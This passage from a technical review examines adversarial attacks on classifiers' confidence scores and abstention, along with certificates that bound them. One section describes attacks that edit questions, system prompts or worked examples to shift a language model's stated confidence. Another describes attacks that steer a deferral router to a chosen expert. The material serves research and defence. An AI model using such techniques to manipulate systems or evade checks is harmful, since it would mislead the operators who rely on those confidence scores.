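EV-AT also had the best averages on CIFAR-10 with the large network, whichever augmentation was used. Its advantage was less consistent elsewhere. On CIFAR-100 with the large network and the basic augmentation, IKL-AT did better than EV-AT in both accuracy (47.93 against 46.93) and AUGRC (17.52 against 18.02). On CIFAR-10 with the small network, plain AT had a slightly better AUGRC than EV-AT with two of the four augmentations.

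Sournac and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows averages over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images for the large network with AugMix.

| Version of EV-AT | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.51 | 6.67 |
| Plain cross-entropy as the clean loss | 69.56 | 7.88 |
| No perturbation of the weights | 68.46 | 8.21 |
| No comparison with attacked images (β = 0) | 20.11 | 37.67 |
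| Comparing α instead of log α | 67.32 | 10.26 |
| Comparing expected probabilities | 64.64 | 10.43 |
| Ordinary KL divergence for D | 70.61 | 7.60 |
| Training attack that maximises cross-entropy | 71.26 | 6.38 |

Perturbing the weights is essential to EV-AT's result. Without it, EV-AT had a worse AUGRC than plain AT with the same augmentation (8.21 against 7.93). IKL-AT is the closest comparison because it also perturbs the weights and uses the same learning rate and schedule. The other five methods, including TRADES-AWP, differ from EV-AT in at least the learning rate and schedule as well as the loss, so the benchmark does not completely isolate the effect of the loss.

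The special training attack, which maximises the change in evidence, contributes less. Training with an attack that maximises cross-entropy instead gave a better AUGRC but lowered accuracy by a quarter of a point.

The version with β = 0 is hard to interpret because its training evidently failed to produce a good classifier even for clean images. It classified only 39% of them correctly, while the ordinary ResNet18 that Galil and El-Yaniv attacked reached 95% on CIFAR-10.

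The results also depend on the two weights in the loss. As λ increased, the uncertainty measures improved on clean and corrupted images, but accuracy under AutoAttack was best at intermediate values. Choosing λ using only clean images could therefore produce a less robust network. As β increased, accuracy and AUGRC under attack both improved up to a point, then worsened.

### What AutoAttack leaves out

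The AUGRC identity makes it possible to check how much of these differences comes from ranking. For plain AT with the basic augmentation, 100 steps of PGD (PGD-100) left an accuracy of 54.42% and an AUROC of 77.69%. The identity gives

0.2231 × 0.5442 × 0.4558 + ½ × 0.4558² = 0.1592

which matches the reported AUGRC of 15.92. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy was 51.63% and AUGRC was 12.32, so the AUROC must have been about 97.5%. The supplement confirms this with a figure of 97.49%.

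On clean images, the same network had an AUROC of only 86.78%. The attack made the network less accurate but apparently made its errors much easier to detect. The same happened with every method, as the next table shows for the large network on CIFAR-10 with the basic augmentation.

| Method | AUROC, clean | AUROC, PGD-100 | AUROC, AutoAttack | Accuracy, PGD-100 | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUGRC, PGD-100 | AUGRC, AutoAttack |
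|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 86.8 | 77.7 | 97.5 | 54.4 | 51.6 | 15.92 | 12.32 |
| AT-AWP | 85.1 | 76.5 | 96.6 | 57.8 | 53.6 | 14.65 | 11.64 |
| TRADES | 79.9 | 77.7 | 93.0 | 55.9 | 52.9 | 15.24 | 12.82 |
| TRADES-AWP | 81.0 | 78.2 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 55.9 | 13.66 | 11.26 |
| IKL-AT | 81.4 | 77.7 | 93.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 13.64 | 11.27 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 80.1 | 76.6 | 93.2 | 53.9 | 50.4 | 16.45 | 14.03 |
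| EV-AT | 85.7 | 79.1 | 97.0 | 58.7 | 55.4 | 13.62 | 10.70 |

A possible explanation is that AutoAttack returns an image unaltered if it cannot make the model misclassify it. The remaining correct answers would then keep their original confidence, which the AUROC would compare with the confidence of errors on altered images. AutoAttack may also stop altering an image once the label is wrong, before the model becomes confident in the wrong answer. Either behaviour would make sense in a test of accuracy.

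The methods' AUROC ranking supports the first part of this explanation. The ranking is almost the same under AutoAttack as on clean images, with only IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP swapping places, but it is quite different under PGD-100. PGD would normally alter every image, including those the network still classifies correctly, and so lower the confidence of correct answers too.

The AutoAttack results of Sournac and colleagues don't support their claim that uncertainty no longer separates correct answers from errors under attack. The AUROC was above 90% for the same networks. Coverage was low at a 5% risk because nearly half of the answers were wrong and some of those errors were among the most confident answers.

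AUGRC under AutoAttack is therefore a poor measure of ranking. Of AT's 12.32, 11.70 is due to accuracy alone and would remain even with perfect ranking. PGD-100 causes fewer wrong answers than AutoAttack but harms abstention more. AT's AUGRC under PGD-100 is 15.92, of which 5.53 comes from poor ranking.

The choice of attack also changes which methods look better. Under AutoAttack, IKL-AT's AUROC is about four points below AT's, but under PGD-100 the two are equal. When the averages over clean and attacked images and all four augmentations use 20-step PGD instead of AutoAttack, IKL-AT has a better AUGRC than AT (8.91 against 9.31), which reverses the benchmark's example. TRADES looks worse than AT under AutoAttack with the basic augmentation but has the better AUGRC under PGD-100.

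Higher accuracy under PGD can still come with poorer ranking. With AutoAugment, a learned set of augmentations, plain adversarial training (AT) was more accurate than TRADES under PGD-100 (59.29% against 56.84%) but had a worse AUGRC (15.63 against 15.18), because its AUROC was only 69.56%. The general warning from Sournac and colleagues holds here, although AT is the method with the poor ranking in this case.

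EV-AT's lead under attack is also smaller with PGD, and its AUGRC under PGD-100 in the table is practically the same as that of IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP. With Cutout, an augmentation that masks parts of the training images, its lead was clearer, at 12.77 against 13.41 for TRADES-AWP. But when every method used entropy as its uncertainty score, EV-AT's figure rose to 13.14 and the others stayed the same, so some of the lead came from the choice of score. With AugMix and entropy, EV-AT scored 13.16 and TRADES-AWP scored 13.28. EV-AT's advantage over TRADES-AWP in these tests is larger on clean images than on attacked ones.

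PGD-100 is not a worst case either, because it isn't designed to produce confident errors and it misses errors that AutoAttack finds. If an attack combined AT's accuracy under AutoAttack (51.63%) with its AUROC under PGD-100 (77.69%), AT's AUGRC would be about 17.3. At the same accuracy, AUGRC would rise to 36.7 if every error had higher confidence than every correct prediction.

Sournac and colleagues report no attack designed to cause accepted errors, force abstention or reverse the ranking. EV-AT trains against an attack on the evidence, but they evaluate it only with PGD and AutoAttack. They cite the consistent gains under those attacks as evidence that the attacks were strong enough, but the gains leave the confidence score largely untested, and ACE would test it directly.

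## Certificates for confidence and abstention

Running ACE on these networks would show how much damage one search can do, but a better search might do more. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's output by more than a stated amount. The worst-case damage is therefore at least what an attack has caused and at most what a certificate allows.

Most certificates cover only the predicted class. A selective classifier also needs bounds on its confidence score, because an attack like ACE can change the score without changing the class.

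### Two ways to limit the change

Randomized smoothing turns any network into one that changes slowly. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input, runs the network on many noisy copies, and names the class that wins most often. Two nearby inputs produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so the vote cannot differ much between them. If the leading class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below R can change the answer, where

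R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, combine this guarantee with one for confidence. Let z be the probability that the network gives to the predicted class, averaged over the noisy copies. After a perturbation of size R or less, that average must lie between

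Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ)

With σ = 0.5, an attacker with a budget of 0.25 cannot move a confidence of 90% below 78% or above 96%.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, explain that the bound is calculated for the function that changes most among all those with the same average as the network at the original input. The formula therefore does not include the network. This means smoothing works even for a model that the tester can only query, but the bound may be pessimistic for the actual network.

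Nobody can compute the averages exactly, so Emde and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allow a 0.1% chance of error. If the sample is not enough to determine the top class, the smoothed classifier abstains, whatever its confidence threshold.

The other approach limits the slope of the network. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If every logit is 1-Lipschitz, an attack of size ε can lower the leading logit by at most ε and raise another by at most ε, so the predicted label cannot change if the leading logit is ahead by more than 2ε. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, pass such logits through a sigmoid function with temperature T. The attack can change the resulting score by at most ε/(4T), which is 0.05 when T = 0.1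 and ε = 0.02.

This takes a single pass through the network and no sampling, but it requires knowing L. Computing L exactly is intractable for an ordinary deep network, and multiplying the constants of the layers gives a very loose bound. Massena and colleagues therefore use networks whose weights are constrained during training to keep L at 1.

### Counting the worst case at a fixed threshold

Bounds on individual inputs also limit selective risk. This follows by simple counting and is not a published result. Take a labelled test set, a fixed threshold θ and a budget. For each input, the certificates have to settle three things:

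- whether an attack can change the predicted class
- the lowest confidence that a correct answer can fall to
- the highest confidence that any wrong class can reach

The tester can then sort the inputs into four groups. The numbers here are invented.

| Group | Inputs | What an attacker may be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct and cannot change, and its confidence stays at or above θ | 700 | Nothing |
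| The answer is correct and cannot change, but its confidence could fall below θ | 150 | Force abstention |
| The answer is wrong or could change, but no wrong class can reach θ | 50 | Force abstention |
| All other inputs | 100 | Get an error accepted |

Let C be the size of the first group and E the size of the last. Whatever the attacker does, the classifier accepts at most E errors and at least C correct answers. Selective risk rises with the number of accepted errors and falls with the number of accepted correct answers, so

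worst-case selective risk ≤ E / (E + C)

which is 100/800, or 12.5%. The same count shows that coverage cannot fall below 700/1,000, or 70%. It therefore limits mass abstention too, which the theorems about rejection mostly leave unpenalised.

The bound applies only to these 1,000 inputs, and a claim about future inputs needs an extra margin for sampling error. If each smoothing certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a tester should expect up to one wrong certificate per 1,000 inputs on average, or require a much smaller chance of error for each. The tester should also choose the threshold using data other than these inputs. Massena and colleagues found an error resembling overfitting in two earlier guarantees of this general kind, and they correct it by using a separate labelled sample.

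The maximum value of C depends heavily on the budget. The next table applies the smoothing formula with σ = 0.5 and a threshold of 90%.

| ℓ2 budget | Confidence a correct answer needs to be sure of acceptance | Highest probability a wrong class can have and still be sure of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 78.3% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 61.1% |
| 1.0 | 99.95% | 23.6% |

At a budget of 1.0, no input could qualify for C in practice. With 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, leaves a margin of about 0.6 percentage points. Even if the network gave the right class a probability of 100% on every copy, the tester could certify an average of only 99.4%, which the formula converts to a lowest confidence of about 70%. More noise would raise this figure, since only the ratio R/σ matters, but it would make the images harder to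 classify.

### Certified calibration

Emde and colleagues use the bounds on individual inputs to limit calibration error. The usual estimate sorts the N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m. They also bound the Brier score, the average of (1 − confidence)² over correct answers and confidence² over errors. Its worst case is easy to find. If no label can change, the attacker does most harm by pushing every correct answer to its lowest possible confidence and every error to its highest.

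Lowering confidence on correct answers and raising it on errors may not maximise calibration error. Suppose one correct answer and one error both have a confidence of 0.5, and an attacker can move each to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a range that lies within one bin. Moving the correct answer to 0.4 and the error to 0.6 leaves the average confidence at 0.5, which equals the accuracy, so calibration error is zero. Moving both to 0.6 raises it to 0.1.

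The attacker must therefore choose a bin and a confidence for every input at once. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation that combines yes-or-no choices with continuous ones, and solve it numerically within minutes. Because the solver may miss the worst combination, they call the result approximate, and unlike the Brier bound it could be too low.

The table shows results for smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. "Calibration training" means further training on perturbations chosen to damage calibration. The table gives results for the better of its two versions.

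| ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy | Worst-case calibration error, adversarial training | Worst-case calibration error, calibration training | Worst-case Brier score, adversarial training | Worst-case Brier score, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 0.087 | 0.081 |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 0.289 | 0.194 |
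| 1.0 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% | 0.363 | 0.249 |

Calibration training helps at larger budgets, but the bounds there are still too weak to be very useful. At a budget of 0.5, the certificate allows confidence to be wrong by up to 41 percentage points on average. On ImageNet, the training changed the results by only 1 to 2%. The starting networks date from 2019, and smoothing can now reach higher accuracies than these.

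The figures also leave out the most vulnerable images, because Emde and colleagues include an image at a given budget only if they can certify its label at that budget. To bound selective risk, an operator has to count the excluded images as possible accepted errors, unless no wrong class can reach the threshold.

### A bound for medical images

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, proposed a cheaper bound for networks that classify medical images. It needs no retraining and no noisy copies, and it gives a separate limit for each confidence bin:

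calibration gap under attack ≤ gap on clean images + √(ln(2/α) / 2m) + L · R

Here m is the number of images in the bin, α = 0.05 is the permitted chance of error, and L is the steepest slope of the confidence score among those images. The middle term allows for sampling error and is 0.14 with 100 images. The bound covers only images far enough from the bin's edges that the attack should not move them into another bin.

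Fillioux and colleagues tested it on 11 sets of medical images with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, using four kinds of attack and random noise. On the eight sets whose test images were similar to the training images, the observed gap for two small vision transformers stayed within the bound in 90% to 99% of bins. (The paper calls this share "coverage", but it is not the share of inputs a classifier answers.) However, the bound was loose, on average 0.32 to 0.50 away from the observed gap on a scale that ends at 1. On the other three sets, whose test images differ from the training images, and with a different network, the bound held in only 23% to 57% of bins.

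The result is not a strict guarantee, for two reasons. First, Fillioux and colleagues estimate L from the slope at the original image, but the slope may be steeper nearby. In a two-class softmax network, confidence changes with the margin at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.01 at 99% confidence and 0.25 at 50%, so a very confident prediction looks safer than it is. Second, the middle term covers chance differences in the bin's accuracy between samples, but it does not limit how many labels an attacker can change. Fillioux and colleagues describe the work as an exploratory first step.

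### Why good calibration does not protect the ranking

Even a guarantee of low calibration error would not show that abstention works. For example, suppose a single bin contains eight correct answers with a confidence of 0.79 and two errors with a confidence of 0.84. The average confidence is 0.80 and the accuracy is 80%, so calibration error is zero. But both errors have higher confidence than every correct answer, so error-detection AUROC is also zero.

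A bound on the Brier score is slightly more informative. At a confidence threshold of 90%, each accepted error adds at least 0.81/N to the score, where N is the number of inputs the score covers. A certified Brier score of 0.081 therefore limits accepted errors to 10% of those inputs. This limit is weak for a classifier that already makes few errors, and counting accepted errors directly from the bounds on individual inputs gives a limit at least as tight.

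Those bounds can certify a ranking directly by showing which correct answers cannot fall below which errors in confidence. An attack can lower the correct answer's score and raise the error's, so the uncertainty doubles. With σ = 0.5 and an attack budget of 0.25, a correct answer at 90% confidence is guaranteed to stay above only those errors that start below 61%, and at a budget of 0.5, only those that start below 24%. Counting the guaranteed pairs would give a certified lower bound on AUROC, but Emde and colleagues certify only calibration.

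### Models that return a set of labels

Conformal prediction handles uncertainty by returning a set of labels instead of abstaining. For example, a sorting machine might return {1, 7} for a smudged digit. In conformal prediction, "coverage" means the probability that the set contains the true label. A machine that always returned all ten digits would have 100% coverage, but a clerk would still have to read every digit.

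The ordinary method gives each possible label a score that is high when the label fits badly, such as 1 minus its probability. To include the true label 90% of the time, it computes the scores of the true labels on, say, 1,000 calibration images and takes the 901st smallest as the threshold q. For a new image, it returns every label with a score of at most q. The 90% guarantee requires new images to come from the same source as the calibration images, so an attack can break it.

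Robust conformal prediction accounts for attacks by enlarging the prediction sets. If an attacker can raise the true label's score by at most Δ, a set that includes every label with a score of at most q + Δ will still contain the true label with the guaranteed probability. Massena and colleagues get Δ from the Lipschitz bound. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, their sets contained 111 labels on average, with 90% coverage guaranteed against any attack with an ℓ2 size of up to 0.02. An earlier smoothing method that used 1,024 noisy copies per image returned all 1,000 labels for every image, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless.

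Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, use smoothing with just one noisy copy per image. Instead of bounding each score, they calibrate for a stricter target:

stricter target = Φ(Φ⁻¹(original target) + R/σ)

With an original target of 90%, σ = 0.5 and an attack budget of 0.25, the stricter target is 96.3%. The probability of including the true label then stays at or above 90% under any attack within that budget. The next table gives the ImageNet results on unaltered images.

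| ℓ2 budget | Average number of labels in a set | Sets with at most one label | Sets with at most five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 14 | 13.9% | 43.0% |
| 0.25 | 34 | 8.2% | 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 98 | 3.6% | 16.0% |
| 1.0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |

A large set of labels is much like an abstention, since a person still has to choose among dozens of them. If this system answered only when the set contained a single label, it would answer at most 8.2% of images at a budget of 0.25.

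The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among those answers. It allows the true label to be missing from 10% of all sets, so if only 8.2% of sets have a single label, every one of those labels could be wrong. If half of all sets had a single label, selective risk could still be as high as 20%. In tests by Zargarbashi and colleagues, small sets contained the true label more often than the guaranteed rate, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

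An attacker can also target the size of the prediction set. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that raises the scores of as many wrong labels as possible above or close to the true label's score, so that any set containing the true label must also contain many others. The attacker does not need to know the threshold. Enlarging the sets in this way is the counterpart of forcing mass abstention, and a guarantee that the set contains the true label does not prevent it.

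A defender can avoid very large sets by accepting a weaker guarantee. Massena and colleagues keep the ordinary sets and certify how far an attack could lower their coverage, for all attack budgets at once. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) instead calibrate on attacked images, aiming to keep coverage within a band such as 87% to 93% over a range of attack strengths. Calibrating with a stronger attack moves the range of strengths upwards but does not widen it. They use a single-step attack, so a more effective attack of the same size could lower coverage further, and the method is not a worst-case certificate.

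### What the guarantees cost

Smoothing needs the most computation. A pipeline that removes noise from ImageNet images and then classifies them took 33 seconds for 1,000 images with one noisy copy of each, and 71 minutes with 128 copies of each. Massena and colleagues' method took 0.012 seconds per image, compared with 7.9 seconds for the smoothing method they tested. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced the number of copies needed for small label sets on CIFAR-10 from about 2,000 to 150 by recording only whether each copy's score passes a threshold.

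With a single copy, the guarantee holds only on average over the random noise, and an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it. Larger budgets also need more calibration data. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, a budget of 0.75 raises the 90% target to 99.7%. With about 205 calibration images, that target allows less than one miss, so the method must return all ten labels. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski used the same noise level and type of score, but many copies per image, and returned an average of 4.6 labels at that budget.

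Accuracy falls because the network has to classify noisy images. Emde and colleagues found that light noise gave better certified Brier scores at small budgets and heavy noise did at large budgets, so an operator has to choose a budget before choosing σ. Limiting a network's slope involves a similar trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

Most of these certificates use ℓ2 budgets, while many of the attacks on confidence used ℓ∞ budgets. To cover every ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, a certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of about 1.7, but certified accuracy is already below 40% at 1.0. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 6.1. The Lipschitz experiment's budget of 0.02 would let an attacker change only about 26 of the photograph's 150,528 values by one brightness step each.

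A budget of 0.25 covers one of the attacks that damaged confidence rankings. At ε = 0.0005, ACE moved an ImageNet photograph a distance of at most 0.19 and still made an ordinary network's ranking worse than random. At ε = 0.005, the distance could reach 1.9, almost twice the budget at which the single-copy method returned all 1,000 labels.

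## Tests on language models, image forensics and deferral to experts

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that classify standard photographs. In other applications, an attacker may edit words instead of pixels, switch to a new image generator, or influence which person reviews a case. Confidence scores are fragile in these settings too, but few of the tests measure what happens to a system that abstains.

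### Confidence stated in words

Developers can't see the internal probabilities of many language models, so they may ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, such as "B, 80%", and compare that number with a threshold. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether small edits to the input text can change the number.

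They attacked Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. For each experiment, they drew 200 questions from one of three sets: medical questions, questions about common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning. They measured confidence in four ways, by asking the model for it directly, asking after step-by-step reasoning, asking separately for each step, and averaging it over several sampled replies.

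The attacks search for edits that lower the model's stated confidence but roughly keep the meaning, and they require access only to the model's replies. The table shows results for one attack, which replaces, swaps or removes words. The figures are averages over the two main models, the three question sets and the four ways of asking. The system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model, and the worked example shows the model how to reply.

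| Text the attacker edits | Average fall in confidence (points) | Questions with a fall | Average fall on those (points) | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 7.6 | 42.5% | 17.6 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| System prompt | 11.2 | 43.0% | 24.5 | 46.0% | 68.3% |
| Worked example | 9.0 | 43.3% | 17.6 | 54.6% | 80.2% |

The largest average fall was about 30 points, for GPT-3.5-turbo on the yes-or-no questions when it gave a confidence score for each step. Asking for confidence at each step usually produced lower scores to begin with, and lower scores were easier to push down. The attack on questions affected the two stronger models less, lowering their scores by just under 5 points on average. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

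Obadinma and Zhu conclude that most of the defences they tried either failed to help or made matters worse.

They also report that an attack can change every answer that was originally right, but this result may be based on very few answers. For Llama-3-8B with step-by-step reasoning on the misconception questions, the shares of right answers changed by the four attacks are all multiples of one-seventh. These shares and those for wrong answers are consistent with only seven of the 200 original answers being right.

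The attacks aim to lower confidence, so the obvious danger to a selective classifier is mass abstention. If the threshold is 80%, a fall in confidence from 90% to 70% sends the question to a person. The number of extra abstentions depends on how many answers start just above the threshold, which an average does not show. The selective risk can't be worked out from the number of changed answers either, because changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question normally makes it right, and a right answer that becomes wrong is not accepted if its confidence also falls below the threshold.

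In one case, however, the figures show that the model remained as confident in many of its new errors as it had been in the original answers. When Llama-3-8B answered the misconception questions directly, the percentages are consistent with 126 right answers and 74 wrong ones. The word-editing attack changed 72 of the right answers, but confidence fell on only 38 of the 200 questions. If both figures describe the same edited questions, at least 34 right answers changed with no loss of confidence. On those questions, a system with a fixed confidence threshold would accept the new answer wherever it had accepted the original.

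Ordinary attacks may be even harder to notice. On a set of film-review sentences that other researchers had altered to cause errors, accuracy fell but average stated confidence dropped by at most 5%. Obadinma and Zhu count this as robustness because the attack barely changes the confidence score, but it is a weakness for an operator who relies on low confidence to catch errors.

They do not report risk-coverage curves. Khanmohammadi and colleagues came closer to this when they tested a fixed threshold.

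### Abstaining when an answer is fragile

Stated confidence ignores how easily a rewording would change the answer. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose abstaining when a model's answer is fragile but the model is not correspondingly uncertain. Their score is

score(x) = sensitivity(x) − λ · entropy(x)

Sensitivity is the average difference between the model's predicted probabilities for x and for slightly reworded versions of x. The system abstains if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The recommended settings are λ = 1 and four rewordings per question, so each question takes five runs of the model.

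The score subtracts entropy, which oddly makes uncertain predictions look safer. The first row below uses an example from the paper, and the other two are invented.

| Prediction | Sensitivity | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, but rewording changes it | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Confident and stable | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Even guess among four answers, stable | 0.01 | 1.39 | −1.38 |

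The rule rejects the highest scores first, so it would reject the confident, stable answer before the pure guess. Hiremath and Hiremath recognise that the score misses such guesses, and suggest adding a separate threshold on entropy. Without that threshold, an attacker who makes the model more uncertain about a wrong answer also makes the system more likely to accept it.

Their results are still better than those of entropy alone. A model they trained to reduce the score answered 74.8% of general-knowledge and reading questions correctly when it never abstained. The next table shows its accuracy among accepted answers.

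| Coverage | Sensitivity minus entropy | Entropy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.2% | 79.1% |
| 80% | 85.2% | 82.1% |
| 70% | 89.1% | 84.3% |

These results provide little evidence about attacks. Hiremath and Hiremath report accuracy on reworded questions (73.1% for their model and 61.8% for an ordinary one) but not how well abstention works on them. They also generated the rewordings with the same procedure they used in training. An attacker could instead look for a wording that produces the same wrong answer even when the system rewords the question, which would make sensitivity low. They name neither the models nor the datasets, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

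The paper also offers a guarantee for the abstention rule:

selective risk ≤ average risk + L · τ + κ

Here L relates changes in the predicted probabilities to changes in risk, and κ allows for questions with several possible meanings. The guarantee is false. Suppose every question asks for the result of a fair coin toss, and the model gives each side a probability of 50%, however the question is worded. Sensitivity is 0 and entropy is 0.69, so the score is −0.69. With τ = −0.69, the system answers every question and gets half of them wrong. With L = 1 and κ = 0, which the paper's assumptions allow, the formula puts the risk at no more than 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is impossible because risk can't be negative.

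The proof has several errors. It replaces the largest sensitivity with the average, which is smaller, and it reverses an inequality involving entropy. It also assumes that the accepted questions are no harder than average, which is what a guarantee for an abstention rule needs to establish. The theorem defines "risk" as the error rate implied by the model's own probabilities, so an error made with 99% confidence counts as a risk of only 1%.

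### Detectors of AI-generated images

Some people have an obvious reason to fool a detector that separates real images from AI-generated ones. In *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet50 on natural photographs and images from the generator Stable Diffusion. It correctly classified 99.79% of unaltered images from the same sources.

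They compared several uncertainty scores for deciding when to abstain. One was the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is less certain the further an image's internal features are from those of the training examples. Others used dropout or measured how much an image would change the network's weights. They also combined six such measures into a weighted sum, choosing its weights and the threshold for abstaining so as to reject errors and keep correct answers.

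The attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and ten steps of PGD, applied to 8,000 natural and 8,000 AI-generated images. Both were designed to cause misclassification, without taking the uncertainty scores into account. On average, the combined score rejected 61% of the errors and 8% of the correct answers. The Gaussian process rejected 80% and 16%, respectively.

The next table gives results for the smallest and largest budgets. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

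| Attack | Uncertainty score | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected | Coverage | Selective risk | Error rate without abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.01 | Combined | 42.9% | 8.3% | 72.5% | 43.5% | 55.3% |
| FGSM, 0.01 | Gaussian process | 50.8% | 5.2% | 69.6% | 39.1% | 55.3% |
| FGSM, 0.05 | Combined | 50.7% | 8.2% | 70.9% | 34.2% | 49.1% |
| FGSM, 0.05 | Gaussian process | 65.1% | 8.7% | 63.6% | 27.0% | 49.1% |
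| PGD, 0.01 | Combined | 74.7% | 6.3% | 49.5% | 32.9% | 64.6% |
| PGD, 0.01 | Gaussian process | 99.7% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 0.7% | 64.6% |
| PGD, 0.05 | Combined | 74.0% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 29.4% | 59.4% |
| PGD, 0.05 | Gaussian process | 100% | 22.0% | 31.6% | 0% | 59.4% |

Abstaining always lowered the error rate, but with the combined score at least 29% of the accepted answers were still wrong. The Gaussian process caught almost every error under PGD, but it left between two-thirds and three-quarters of the images to a person.

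These figures are hard to trust because Yumlembam and colleagues do not explain how they set the threshold for attacked images. The combined score rejected 33% of correct answers on unaltered images but only 6% to 9% under attack. One of the dropout scores went from rejecting 79% of correct answers to rejecting none. An attack on the classifier would not normally make the system accept so many more correct answers. The threshold may have been fitted to the attacked images, which an operator could not do without knowing which images were attacked and which answers were wrong.

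The attacks were also weak. Accuracy under PGD rose from 35.5% to 40.6% as the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.05, even though a larger budget allows every change a smaller one does and so should never make an attack less harmful. The budgets apply to rescaled pixel values, so 0.01 is only about 0.6 of a brightness step, which is too small to save exactly in an ordinary image file.

A stronger test would include the uncertainty score in the attacker's objective. The distance-based detector in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests failed under this kind of attack. The Gaussian process might well fail too, since both scores depend on how close an image's features are to those of known examples.

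Someone who wants to pass off an AI-generated image as real may not need to perturb it. Yumlembam and colleagues kept the threshold they had chosen on Stable Diffusion images and tested faces from another generator, StyleGAN3. The classifier labelled all 1,420 faces natural, and the combined score rejected only 29% of these errors. With 1,178 real faces included, the selective risk was 50%, compared with 55% without abstention. On Midjourney images, the combined score rejected 87% of errors and cut the risk from 34% to 11%, but it also rejected almost half of the correct answers.

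### Changing who decides

When a classifier abstains, someone else has to decide. In a hospital, that could be any of several specialists with different skills. Learning to defer uses a router to send each input either to the main model or to one of several experts. In the two-stage version, the designer trains the router after the model and the experts are fixed.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, showed that an attacker can alter an input so that the router makes a poor choice. An untargeted attack sends the input to any decision-maker other than the best one, while a targeted attack sends it to one the attacker has chosen. For example, an attacker could overload one expert with work, or steer extra cases to an accomplice who earns a fee for each.

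The first test used CIFAR-100 and three simulated experts. The experts were right 94% of the time on 58, 47 and 5 of the 100 classes respectively and guessed on the rest, so the third was almost useless. The table compares an ordinary router with SARD, the paper's defence.

| Attack | Accuracy of the chosen decision-maker alone | Ordinary router | SARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.8% | 67.0% |
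| Untargeted | – | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Send to the main model | 61.0% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Send to expert 1 | 53.9% | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Send to expert 2 | 45.1% | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Send to expert 3 | 5.8% | 13.4% | 64.8% |

With the ordinary router, accuracy under most targeted attacks was almost the same as that of the decision-maker the attacker chose, which suggests that the attacker controlled where nearly every image was sent. The untargeted attack lowered accuracy more than sending every image to the main model or to either of the first two experts would, because it can pick an unsuitable expert for each image.

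SARD trains the router to keep its preferences steady. The training loss has a term for each possible decision-maker j, and each term has the form

ordinary loss for choosing j + ν · largest change in j's lead over the others

The lead over each alternative is the router's score for j minus its score for that alternative. PGD searches for the allowed perturbation that changes these leads most, and ν sets the size of the penalty. This method is similar to defences that limit how far an attacker can move a confidence score, except that here the scores determine who answers.

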